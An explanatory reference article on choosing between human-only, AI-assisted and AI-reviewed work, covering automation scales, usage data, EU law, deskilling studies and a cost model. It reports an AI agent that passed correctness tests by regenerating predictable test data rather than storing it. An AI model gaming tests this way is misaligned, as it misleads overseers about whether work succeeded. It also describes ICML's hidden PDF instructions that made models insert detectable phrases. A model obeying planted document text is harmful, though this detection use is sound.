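# Human-only, AI-assisted and AI-executed work with human review: how to choose between them

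## The three modes and how they differ

People can divide a task with artificial intelligence (AI) in three ways. In human-only work, a person does the task without seeing any AI output. In AI-assisted work, a person does the task and decides each step, using suggestions, drafts or predictions from an AI. In AI-executed work with review, an AI completes the task from an instruction, and a person accepts, corrects or rejects the result before anyone uses it. A fourth arrangement, full automation, puts the AI's result into use without a person checking it. It serves mainly as a comparison case, although AI-executed work becomes full automation if nobody actually does the review.

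Engineers have had to choose between such arrangements since the early days of autopilots and remote-controlled vehicles. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write, program and extract data from documents on request, have brought the choice into ordinary office work. Older AI tools usually did one job, such as marking suspicious spots on an X-ray, and their design determined how people worked with them. With a general-purpose model available, the same person can do the same task in any of the three modes, so someone has to choose.

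### Three questions that separate the modes

Three questions tell the modes apart: who produces the work, who decides what goes into it, and when the person first sees AI output.

| Mode | Who produces the work | Who decides | When the person first sees AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | The person | The person | Never, or only after finishing |
| AI-assisted | The person, with material from the AI | The person, step by step | During the work |
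| AI-executed with review | The AI | The person, once the result is complete | When the result arrives |
| Full automation | The AI | Nobody, case by case | Possibly never |

For example, an analyst at an investment fund might need the 2025 greenhouse-gas emissions of 200 companies. The figures are in company reports, mostly PDFs, and are awkward to extract. Companies separate their direct emissions (Scope 1) from those of the energy they buy (Scope 2). Many give two Scope 2 figures, calculated by different methods. Some report in tonnes and others in thousands of tonnes, and a footnote may correct the previous year's figure.

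Working alone, the analyst opens each report, finds the emissions table, reads the footnotes, chooses one of the two Scope 2 figures, converts the unit and types the result into a spreadsheet. Repeating these steps for 200 companies takes a while.

With AI assistance, the analyst still goes through the reports one by one. The AI highlights the likely table and proposes a figure, perhaps noting that the unit is thousands of tonnes. The analyst looks at the table, accepts or ignores the figure, and moves on. She enters every number in the spreadsheet herself, so she knows how each one got there.

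In the third mode, she gives the AI all 200 files and an instruction ("for each company, record Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions for 2025 in tonnes, with the page number"). The AI returns a finished spreadsheet. She then opens the reports at the pages given, compares the figures, and accepts, corrects or rejects each entry. If she instead sends the spreadsheet straight into the fund's risk model, she has fully automated the extraction, regardless of how the fund labels the process.

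The line between assistance and execution is blurry. An AI that proposes one figure at a time is assisting, and an AI that returns 200 at once has executed the task, but ten at a time is harder to classify. It probably helps to ask whether the analyst made the decisions during the work or has to reconstruct them afterwards. For example, an analyst who chose between the two Scope 2 methods knows which one produced the figure "48,200", but an analyst who receives that figure in a finished spreadsheet must work out which method the AI used.

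Timing affects whether the person's judgement is independent of the AI's. If the analyst extracts the figures alone and only then compares them with an AI's list, her extraction remains human-only work, and each report has had two separate readings. If she sees the AI's figures first, her own reading may be influenced by them.

### Modes attach to subtasks

Extraction is only one part of the analyst's project. The project also involves deciding which companies matter, finding their reports, estimating emissions for companies that published nothing, and writing up what the numbers mean for the fund. The analyst might choose the companies alone, then have an AI find the reports and extract the data for her to review. She might estimate the missing values with suggestions from an AI, and let a script convert thousands of tonnes into tonnes without any review. Calling the whole project "AI-assisted"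 would hide most of these differences. A mode applies to a subtask, and nearly every project of any size mixes several modes.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out an early scale of automation, with ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At levels 2 to 4 the computer helps with the choice, from listing the options to recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in the time allowed. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards.

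Level 1 corresponds to human-only work, levels 2 to 4 to AI-assisted work, and level 5 to AI-executed work with review. If the reviewer is busy or inattentive, work waits at level 5 but goes through unchecked at level 6.

A single number poorly describes the level of automation in a job with several parts. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) split the job into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For the analyst, acquiring means finding the report and the right table, analysing means working out which row holds Scope 2 and what the unit is, deciding means settling on the figure, and acting means entering it in the database. An AI could handle the first two stages almost entirely and leave the third to her, which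 is roughly how AI-assisted extraction works.

### Epoch AI's scale

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a newer scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It divides the research work of companies that build the most capable AI models into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The scale is meant for forecasting, since rating each task would let observers follow how close AI has come to doing AI research by itself. O\*NET is a US catalogue of about 1,000 jobs and their tasks, which Epoch found far too coarse for this purpose. Epoch's category for running experiments and systems, for example, is divided into monitoring runs, looking after the hardware and keeping the public service stable, and each of these is divided further into tasks.

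Epoch's researchers split a task into parts if AI would plausibly automate those parts at very different times. Someone planning a project can likewise split a task whose parts call for different modes.

The levels run from 0 to 5, or AL0 to AL5 for "automation level".

| Level | What the AI contributes | What the person does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything | Human-only |
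| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of write-ups | The same work in the same way as before | AI-assisted, barely |
| AL2, assists | Meaningful speed-ups or improvements to parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything | AI-assisted |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task, under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces | Between AI-assisted and AI-executed with review |
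| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves outputs | AI-executed with review |
| AL5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing | Full automation |

The AL levels don't match the three modes exactly in several places. At AL1 the AI barely changes the work, and most people would say they had done it themselves. But human-only work excludes any AI output while the person is working, so even an AI lookup makes the task AI-assisted. This distinction hardly matters for an internal memo, but it matters a good deal when the task is meant to show what a person can do unaided.

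AL3 spans two modes because it covers two sizes of task. If the AI writes each chapter of a report and a person checks and joins them, each chapter is AI-executed work with human review, while the report as a whole looks more like AI-assisted work. Splitting the task into subtasks usually resolves the ambiguity.

At AL4 the person corrects the AI while it works, rather than only inspecting the result at the end. The person also "approves outputs", which can mean anything from recalculating every number to clicking a button. AL5 allows for "little or no" human involvement, so work that gets an occasional spot check would still count as AL5.

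A larger gap is that Epoch's levels measure how much the AI contributes but not when the person first sees its contribution. Two analysts could both be working at AL2 even if one notes her own figure before looking at the AI's suggestion and the other looks at the suggestion first. The ratings are also judgements by Epoch's researchers, who call them quite subjective, about how far current AI automates a type of task. A mode is a decision about a particular piece of work, so a fund could have good reasons to keep a task in human hands even where Epoch would rate it AL4.

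### How people divide work with AI in practice

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by the AI company Anthropic on how people use its model, Claude, sorts conversations into five types by having Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts. In directive conversations, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user asks for a result and then for a change to it, such as a more casual version of an email. Anthropic groups these two types as automation and the other three as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude refine something together. In learning, the user wants an explanation, and in validation, the user wants feedback on existing work.

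*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) classed 52% of conversations on the chat site Claude.ai in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. In January 2025 the shares were 56% and 41%. By August automation led by 49% to 47% (calculated from the changes Anthropic reports), as directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total. The directive share then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new product features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have led users back to collaborating with the model.

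The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), reported that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. The trade publication PPC Land gives the new share as 53%. February's is the latest headline figure because the main text of the newest edition, from June, gives no overall split.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface delegate more than people who use Claude.ai. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation, against about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The March edition reports that automation in this use had fallen sharply by February, so the 77% is probably out of date.

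People often seem to use the mode their tool makes easiest. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations in chat and Cowork, a Claude product for longer office tasks, with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work for hours by itself. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session with the same kind of output had a single human prompt. More capable models explain only part of the overall difference in AI autonomy. With the same model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point autonomy scale.

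The 52% counted as augmentation doesn't measure the share of work that a person checks, because the transcripts don't include what users do after the conversation ends. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* nevertheless describes augmentation as users reviewing outputs and making the final decisions. If two analysts each upload a company report and ask for the Scope 1 figure, their transcripts are identical and both count as automation, even if one then checks the number against the report and the other copies it straight into the spreadsheet. The first analyst did AI-executed work with review, and the second automated the task fully. A third analyst who spends ten messages on the table's layout may well count under augmentation without ever having opened the report.

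The automation category, by contrast, includes some work that users review. Anthropic counts an exchange as automation when a user asks for a more casual email, though the user has presumably read the first draft, which is a kind of review. The overall split also includes many conversations unrelated to a job. In February, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal, such as questions about sports results, and another 12% were coursework. The data cannot include human-only work.

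People may not read everything they receive. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read all the output of their Claude agents.

### Terms for errors and review

A reviewer can read a result and still miss errors in it. For example, if an AI fills in 1,000 emissions figures and 50 of them are wrong, a person who reads all 1,000 may not find all 50 errors.

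The AI error rate, *p*, is the share of AI results that contain an error that matters. If 50 of 1,000 figures contain such an error, *p* is 5%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong results that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 has a *d* of 80%, and the other 10 are escaped errors, which pass review and get used. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct results that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer rejects 19 of the 950 correct figures, *f* is 2%.

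The AI and the task determine *p*, while *d* and *f* also depend on the reviewer and on how the review works. Without any review, *d* is zero and all 50 errors escape. A reviewer who looks at every row can still miss nearly all of them. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. For example, an analyst might not open a report to check a figure because the AI attached no warning to it.

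## Rules and purposes that settle the mode in advance

Some constraints on the choice of mode apply no matter how accurate the AI is. A law may forbid an organisation to act on an AI's result that nobody has looked at, or a task may serve its purpose only if a person does it unaided. Looking for such constraints before comparing costs and errors saves time. Most legal rules exclude only full automation, but a task meant to teach a skill or measure human performance can require human-only work.

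### EU law on decisions about people

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job and wants an AI to screen them. EU law restricts this much more than using AI to extract emissions figures, because the decision matters a great deal to the applicants.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Ending a benefit payment, for example, has a legal effect. The preamble's examples of similarly significant effects are refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention.

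An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives the right to obtain human intervention as an example.

The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*), so a company can't just automate a decision and wait for someone to object. The court took this view in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on the score, even though the lender formally made the decision. The same reasoning could apply to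 a common way of screening job applicants. If an AI ranks all 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the AI has arguably rejected the other 380 by itself.

Article 22 therefore rules out full automation for such decisions, unless an exception applies, but allows the other modes. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's version of the GDPR now includes a similar test in its section *Automated individual decision-making*, under which a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The UK has otherwise loosened its rules, and organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards.

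The EU may also amend Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Barczentewicz reports that the May 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, kept the "right not to be subject" wording. The member states have since agreed their negotiating position, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. For now the existing article applies.

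### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Annex I covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider and the company with the vacancy is the deployer.

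Article 14 is mainly about design. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
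- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system on workers, an employer must tell them and their representatives. The company in the example would have to inform the applicants.

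Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. A system could act first while someone watches and intervenes, which resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale more than level 5. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in CCTV footage, where at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. For most other decisions about people, the duty to have a person decide comes from Article 22 of the GDPR.

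The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU postponed them by publishing Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. A company that uses AI to screen applicants in 2026 is already bound by Article 22 of the GDPR, but Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act won't apply until December 2027.

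It is unclear how much the AI Act's reference to automation bias will achieve. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, while much of the bias depends on the setting in which deployers use the system. A warning on the recruiter's screen might satisfy the awareness requirement even if she has no time to open the applications. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist can establish that there is a trained reviewer, but it takes an experiment to estimate what share of errors the reviewer catches.

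### Objections to mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and cites evidence that people are bad at the checking the policies assign to them. They follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones, so the oversight gives little protection. But Green argues that requiring it makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because the agency can point to the person overseeing the system, and that it shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to that person.

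Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then present evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this case before the agency could go ahead. If no form of oversight works, the agency would have to do without the algorithm rather than automate fully.

How far the argument extends beyond government probably depends on whether the reviewer can check the AI's output against something. The analyst can open a company's report to the cited page and see whether the emissions figure is there. A judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't look up the answer, and may never learn it if the defendant stays in jail. Green's objection is therefore much stronger for the judge than for the analyst. Hiring falls in between, because a recruiter can verify a claimed qualification but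 not how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system often absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had limited control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the plane. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice in flying by hand.

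The aftermath of an accident in Arizona fits her description. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

An office can create the same situation without any machinery. If the recruiter must approve the AI's decisions on all 400 applicants in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Her name will be on every rejection, but she won't have had time to examine the applications properly.

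Full automation removes the overworked recruiter, but there are still good reasons to keep a person responsible for hiring decisions. An applicant may have a gap in her CV because she was caring for a parent, and someone needs to be able to hear that and change the decision. Under full automation, she may have nobody to turn to. A person who has to give reasons for a rejection also has a motive to be careful, because she can face questions and sanctions.

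Elish objects to responsibility without control, so one answer is to make each person responsible for what they control. The recruiter can answer for the cases she had time and authority to examine, while the manager who gave her 72 seconds per applicant should answer for that choice. If the company can't give her enough time to review an AI's verdicts, it can limit the AI to a smaller task, such as finding the relevant passages in each application, or not use it at all.

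### Learning and keeping skills

Sometimes the result of a task matters less than what the person learns by doing it. A trainee who hands an exercise to an AI may get a correct solution and learn nothing. People may also lose skills they stop using.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among experienced doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth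 that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall is large for such a short time, and it occurred among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The centres' total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study covers only 19 doctors and doesn't show whether their detection rate would recover after some practice without AI.

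*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial on learning something new with AI. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, which was able to write the correct code if asked, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

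The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). This is a concern for AI-executed work because reviewers of AI-written code need that skill.

How the participants used the assistant seemed to matter too. Those who had it write everything mostly did badly on the quiz, while some who asked it for explanations scored about as well as people without AI. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits at random, so stronger or more curious programmers may have asked more questions. The trial was also small, used one library, and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show what they would have remembered a month later or learned over a longer project.

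Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence for keeping some work human-only, though neither can establish how much. If people do a task in order to learn, having AI execute it defeats the purpose, and AI assistance is safest when it explains the material and leaves the solution to the learner. An exam of what someone can do unaided has to be human-only. Where people need to keep a skill, perhaps because they review AI output or take over when the AI fails, an organisation can reserve a regular share of cases for unaided work and watch whether performance on them falls.

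### Work that must be independent of AI

Some tasks produce a standard for judging other work. For example, a *human baseline* measures how well people do a task without AI, so that researchers can compare an AI with them. A *reference label* is an answer that researchers treat as correct when they score an AI. Both lose their value if the person producing them saw the AI's answer first.

In the emissions example, suppose again that an AI gets 50 of 1,000 figures wrong (*p* = 5%), and someone then prepares the reference answers by correcting what looks wrong in the AI's spreadsheet. If she finds 40 of the errors, the other 10 become part of the reference, and the AI's measured error rate is 4%. If she finds only 20, the measured rate falls to 2%, so the AI appears more accurate when she misses more errors. Provided she adds no errors of her own, the measured rate is the true error rate multiplied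 by her detection rate, *p* × *d*.

To avoid this, the analyst could take a random sample of reports and extract the figures herself before she opens the AI's spreadsheet.

Baselines are harder to protect when participants work online, because they can quietly ask a chatbot. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, compared people's decisions with those of 21 language models. To keep AI out of the human responses, they tracked mouse movements and departures from the study's window, and added a hidden checkbox to catch AI agents. Of the 344 people they recruited for their first experiment, 107 failed the quality checks. Many of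 these may just have been inattentive, but if enough of them had used a chatbot to answer, the study would have partly compared language models with each other.

Peer review raises a similar problem. A conference asks several researchers to review each paper because they may notice different things. If they all ask the same AI for the paper's weaknesses, their reviews may all repeat the same opinion.

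The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences, set two policies on using language models in peer review. Policy A made reviewing human-only by prohibiting reviewers from using them. Policy B allowed AI assistance but kept the judgement with the reviewer, who could use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish wording, but not to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own submission if they also followed it as reviewers.

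The organisers enforced Policy A by hiding instructions in the papers' PDF files. These tended to make a model include certain phrases in its review, which the organisers could search for. They found 795 reviews that broke the policy and rejected 497 papers by the reviewers responsible. The true number was probably higher, because the method catches only reviewers who give the file to a model and leave the phrases in. These reviewers had agreed to work without AI, so a rule against AI evidently needs some way of checking compliance.

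### What people want to do themselves

People also have preferences about which work to hand over. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan asked Americans how much AI should be involved in each of 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. The options were no AI, a person leading with AI help, an AI leading and asking for suggestions or confirmation, and full automation. Respondents most often chose a person leading with AI help. On average, they did not favour full automation for any task.

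The survey predates today's language models, and each of its two versions collected only about five answers per task. Respondents also disagreed a lot, with "breaking up with your romantic partner" among the most contentious tasks. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI and had no statistically significant correlation with how risky people considered a task. If people now trust AI more than they did in 2019, their preferences may well have changed too.

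Collins and colleagues studied how much performance people would give up for the sake of someone's enjoyment. In their first experiment, 200 US participants played managers who assigned projects either to an AI or to a human worker. For each project they saw the difference in expected accuracy between the two. They also saw how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with her usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each participant decided 63 cases. The researchers then fitted this model to the choices:

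Pr(assign to the human) = σ(β₀ + β_acc × accuracy difference + β_enj × enjoyment)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the accuracy difference is the human's accuracy minus the AI's. Dividing β_acc by β_enj gives an exchange rate of 3.46, the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, participants tended to give the project to the worker only if she would enjoy it at least about 35 points more than her usual task. Dislike counted for more than enjoyment, with a rate of 3.01 for projects the worker would like less than her usual task and 4.05 for those she would like more.

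In the second experiment, 600 other participants were also told whether the stakes were low, medium or high. The exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high stakes. So people gave enjoyment less weight as the stakes rose, but they didn't ignore it.

Most of the 21 language models responded more strongly to the stakes than people did. At high stakes, 11 of them had exchange rates above 20, which in this experiment means they chose the more accurate worker whenever accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. At low stakes, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. A firm that lets a language model assign its work may therefore get a different division of labour than its managers would choose.

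The participants weren't real managers, and nobody had to do the projects they assigned. They also knew both accuracies in advance, which real managers seldom do. Collins and colleagues didn't ask workers what they wanted. The participants also couldn't choose AI-executed work with review, although the researchers mention that AI may take over enjoyable tasks and leave people with the less pleasant job of checking its output. The results can't show how much accuracy a manager should give up to spare someone that job.

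Preferences rarely rule out a mode the way a law does, but they can settle the choice when doing the work is the point, as when someone writes poems for pleasure or a condolence letter to a friend. In most paid work, preferences are one factor among several, and a manager can ask the people concerned before deciding.

### A checklist

The questions below go from the strictest constraint to the loosest, and the first "yes" answer determines the category. They work best for subtasks, since a project that includes an exam or a baseline usually includes other work too.

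| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Does a law, a contract or the rules of an exam or conference forbid AI for this task? | Must be human-only |
| Will the result serve as a human baseline, a reference label or an independent opinion? | Must be human-only, at least until the person has recorded an answer |
| Is the purpose to practise a skill unaided, or is doing the work the point? | Must be human-only |
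| Would the decision have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with no exception under Article 22? | Must have a human decision |
| Does someone have to answer for each result, or be able to hear an objection before it takes effect? | Must have a human decision |
| None of these? | Open to comparison |

A rule that requires a human decision excludes full automation. It also excludes AI-executed work with human review if the reviewer lacks the time, authority or information to find errors. Even when a task leaves the choice of mode open, it may still need human oversight if it counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

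## Comparing the modes by expected cost

If no rule or purpose determines the mode, the analyst can choose the one with the lowest expected cost. A mode's expected cost is the cost of doing the work plus the average loss from errors, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. An AI that writes a report for $5 is expensive if one report in ten contains an error that costs the firm $50,000, because the average loss is then $5,000 per report.

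### Estimating the features of a task

The comparison depends mainly on five features of the task: how often the AI gets it wrong, how long the task takes to do and to check, how much an undetected error costs, whether people can undo the damage, and how fully someone can specify the task in advance.

The AI error rate, *p*, depends on which errors matter, so the analyst should decide that first. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met all of the experts' criteria on 33.2% of tasks, the best result in a September comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. If missing any criterion counts as an error, *p* is about 67%. But tasks average about 13 criteria, and someone who cares about only two or three of them would probably find far fewer errors.

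Public test scores are therefore a poor substitute for an error rate the analyst measures herself. She can give the AI some companies she has already covered, compare the results with hers, and count how many contain an error that matters. A small sample can mislead her, though. If she finds no such errors in 30 results, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%.

She can estimate the times by logging a few cases in each mode. Review time should include writing the instruction and opening the sources, and human-only time should include any time people spend checking their own results. People make errors too, which is easy to forget when judging an AI. She can estimate the human error rate by having a colleague repeat a sample of tasks without seeing the first person's answers.

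The loss from an escaped error, *L*, takes more guesswork. The analyst can ask who will use the figure, how soon someone would notice a mistake, and how much correcting it would cost. Suppose her colleagues notice 90% of wrong figures before the fund trades on them, and each correction costs $500. Each of the other 10% leads to a trading loss of $40,000. The average loss is then 0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $40,000, or $4,450. If the fund's software traded on every figure immediately, nobody could catch a mistake first, and *L* would be $40,000.

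Reversibility enters the comparison through *L*. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends more realistic tests and more human attention for hard-to-reverse changes in software written by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves. When an agent has a question and nobody is available to answer it, the paper would allow only reversible actions.

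The remaining feature is how fully someone can specify the task. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255. An engineer can state the correct output for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Office tasks can rarely be specified this fully. "Write a profile of each company's emissions" leaves open whether to include suppliers' emissions and how to treat a merger. The AI has to guess, which raises *p*, and the reviewer has to work out what it guessed, which takes time. One rough test is to give the instruction to a colleague from outside the project and count the questions she asks before she can start.

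### Why some work is cheap to check

Two cells in the same spreadsheet can take very different amounts of time to check. If the AI gives the page number for an emissions figure, checking it can take one minute, even if finding it took ten. But if the AI leaves a cell blank because it found no Scope 1 figure, the reviewer has to search the report herself to confirm that, which amounts to doing the task.

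Code with good tests is among the easiest work to check. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For a function that converts thousands of tonnes into tonnes, a test might supply 48.2 and check that the output is 48,200. Someone has to spend time beforehand deciding what the code should do, but the computer can then repeat the comparison in seconds after every change. If a test fails, the AI can try again before a person looks at the code.

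Writing tests takes work. If a project has none, writing them adds to the first task, and the extra work is worthwhile only if people keep changing the code.

Passing the tests also guarantees less than it seems to. Krentsel and colleagues describe three gaps: the tests may miss cases that the requirements cover, the requirements may omit something people want, and the test conditions may differ from those in real use. In their example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test because it regenerated the predictable values in the test data instead of storing them. It would have been useless for real data.

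A reviewer who relies entirely on tests has a detection rate of zero for errors the tests don't cover. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for evaluating AI, in which 7.8% of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests failed the developers' own tests. A reviewer who looked only at the benchmark result would have accepted all the solutions that failed.

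A judgement about a body of research is much harder to check. Suppose the fund asks whether mandatory reporting leads companies to cut their emissions, and an AI writes two pages citing 12 studies and concludes that the effect is small. The reviewer can confirm fairly quickly that the studies exist and contain the quoted numbers. But the conclusion also depends on which studies the AI left out and how much weight it gave to weak ones. She has to search the literature to find missing studies and read the cited ones to judge the weighting. This takes her nearly as long as writing the answer herself.

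She could stop after checking the citations, which would take perhaps half an hour. Her detection rate would then be high for invented references but close to zero for a one-sided selection of sources. A review that people call quick may cover only the errors that take little time to find.

### The formulas

The formulas below are this reference's own simple model. They give the expected cost of one task in each mode:

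- Human-only: wT_h + e_h·L
- AI-assisted: a + wT_a + e_a·L
- AI-executed with review: a + wT_r + q(wT_h + e_h·L) + p(1 − d)L, where q = pd + (1 − p)f

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Cost of one hour of a person's time | $100 |
| T_h | Hours to do the task alone | 4 |
| T_a | Hours to do it with AI assistance | 3 |
| T_r | Hours to instruct the AI and review its result | 0.75 |
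| a | Cost of using the AI for one task | $5 |
| e_h | Share of human-only results with an error that matters | 4% |
| e_a | Share of AI-assisted results with an error that matters | 3% |
| p | AI error rate | 15% |
| d | Detection rate | 70% |
| f | False rejection rate | 5% |
| q | Share of AI results that the reviewer rejects | 14.75% |
| L | Average loss from an escaped error | Varies |

In human-only work, the firm pays for the person's time and bears the loss from their errors. AI assistance adds the cost of the AI and changes both the time and the error rate.

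In the third formula, the firm always pays for the AI and the review. The reviewer rejects a share *q* of the results, made up of the wrong ones she catches (pd) and the correct ones she rejects by mistake ((1 − p)f). Someone redoes each rejected task by hand, at the full cost of human-only work and with the same risk of error. The last term is the loss from errors the reviewer misses. Full automation would cost a + pL, because nobody reviews or redoes anything.

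The AI's own cost usually matters least. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. At these prices, an AI that reads 300,000 tokens and writes 40,000 costs $5, the same as three minutes of the analyst's time.

### A worked example

Suppose the fund wants a profile of each company's emissions, with the figures, the trend and the reasons for it. The values in the table are invented.

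Out of 2,000 such profiles, the AI gets 300 wrong. The reviewer catches 210 of them and misses 90. She also rejects 85 of the 1,700 correct ones, so someone has to redo 295 profiles and gets about 12 wrong. About 102 profiles (5.1%) therefore go into use with errors, compared with 80 if people worked alone and 60 if they had AI assistance.

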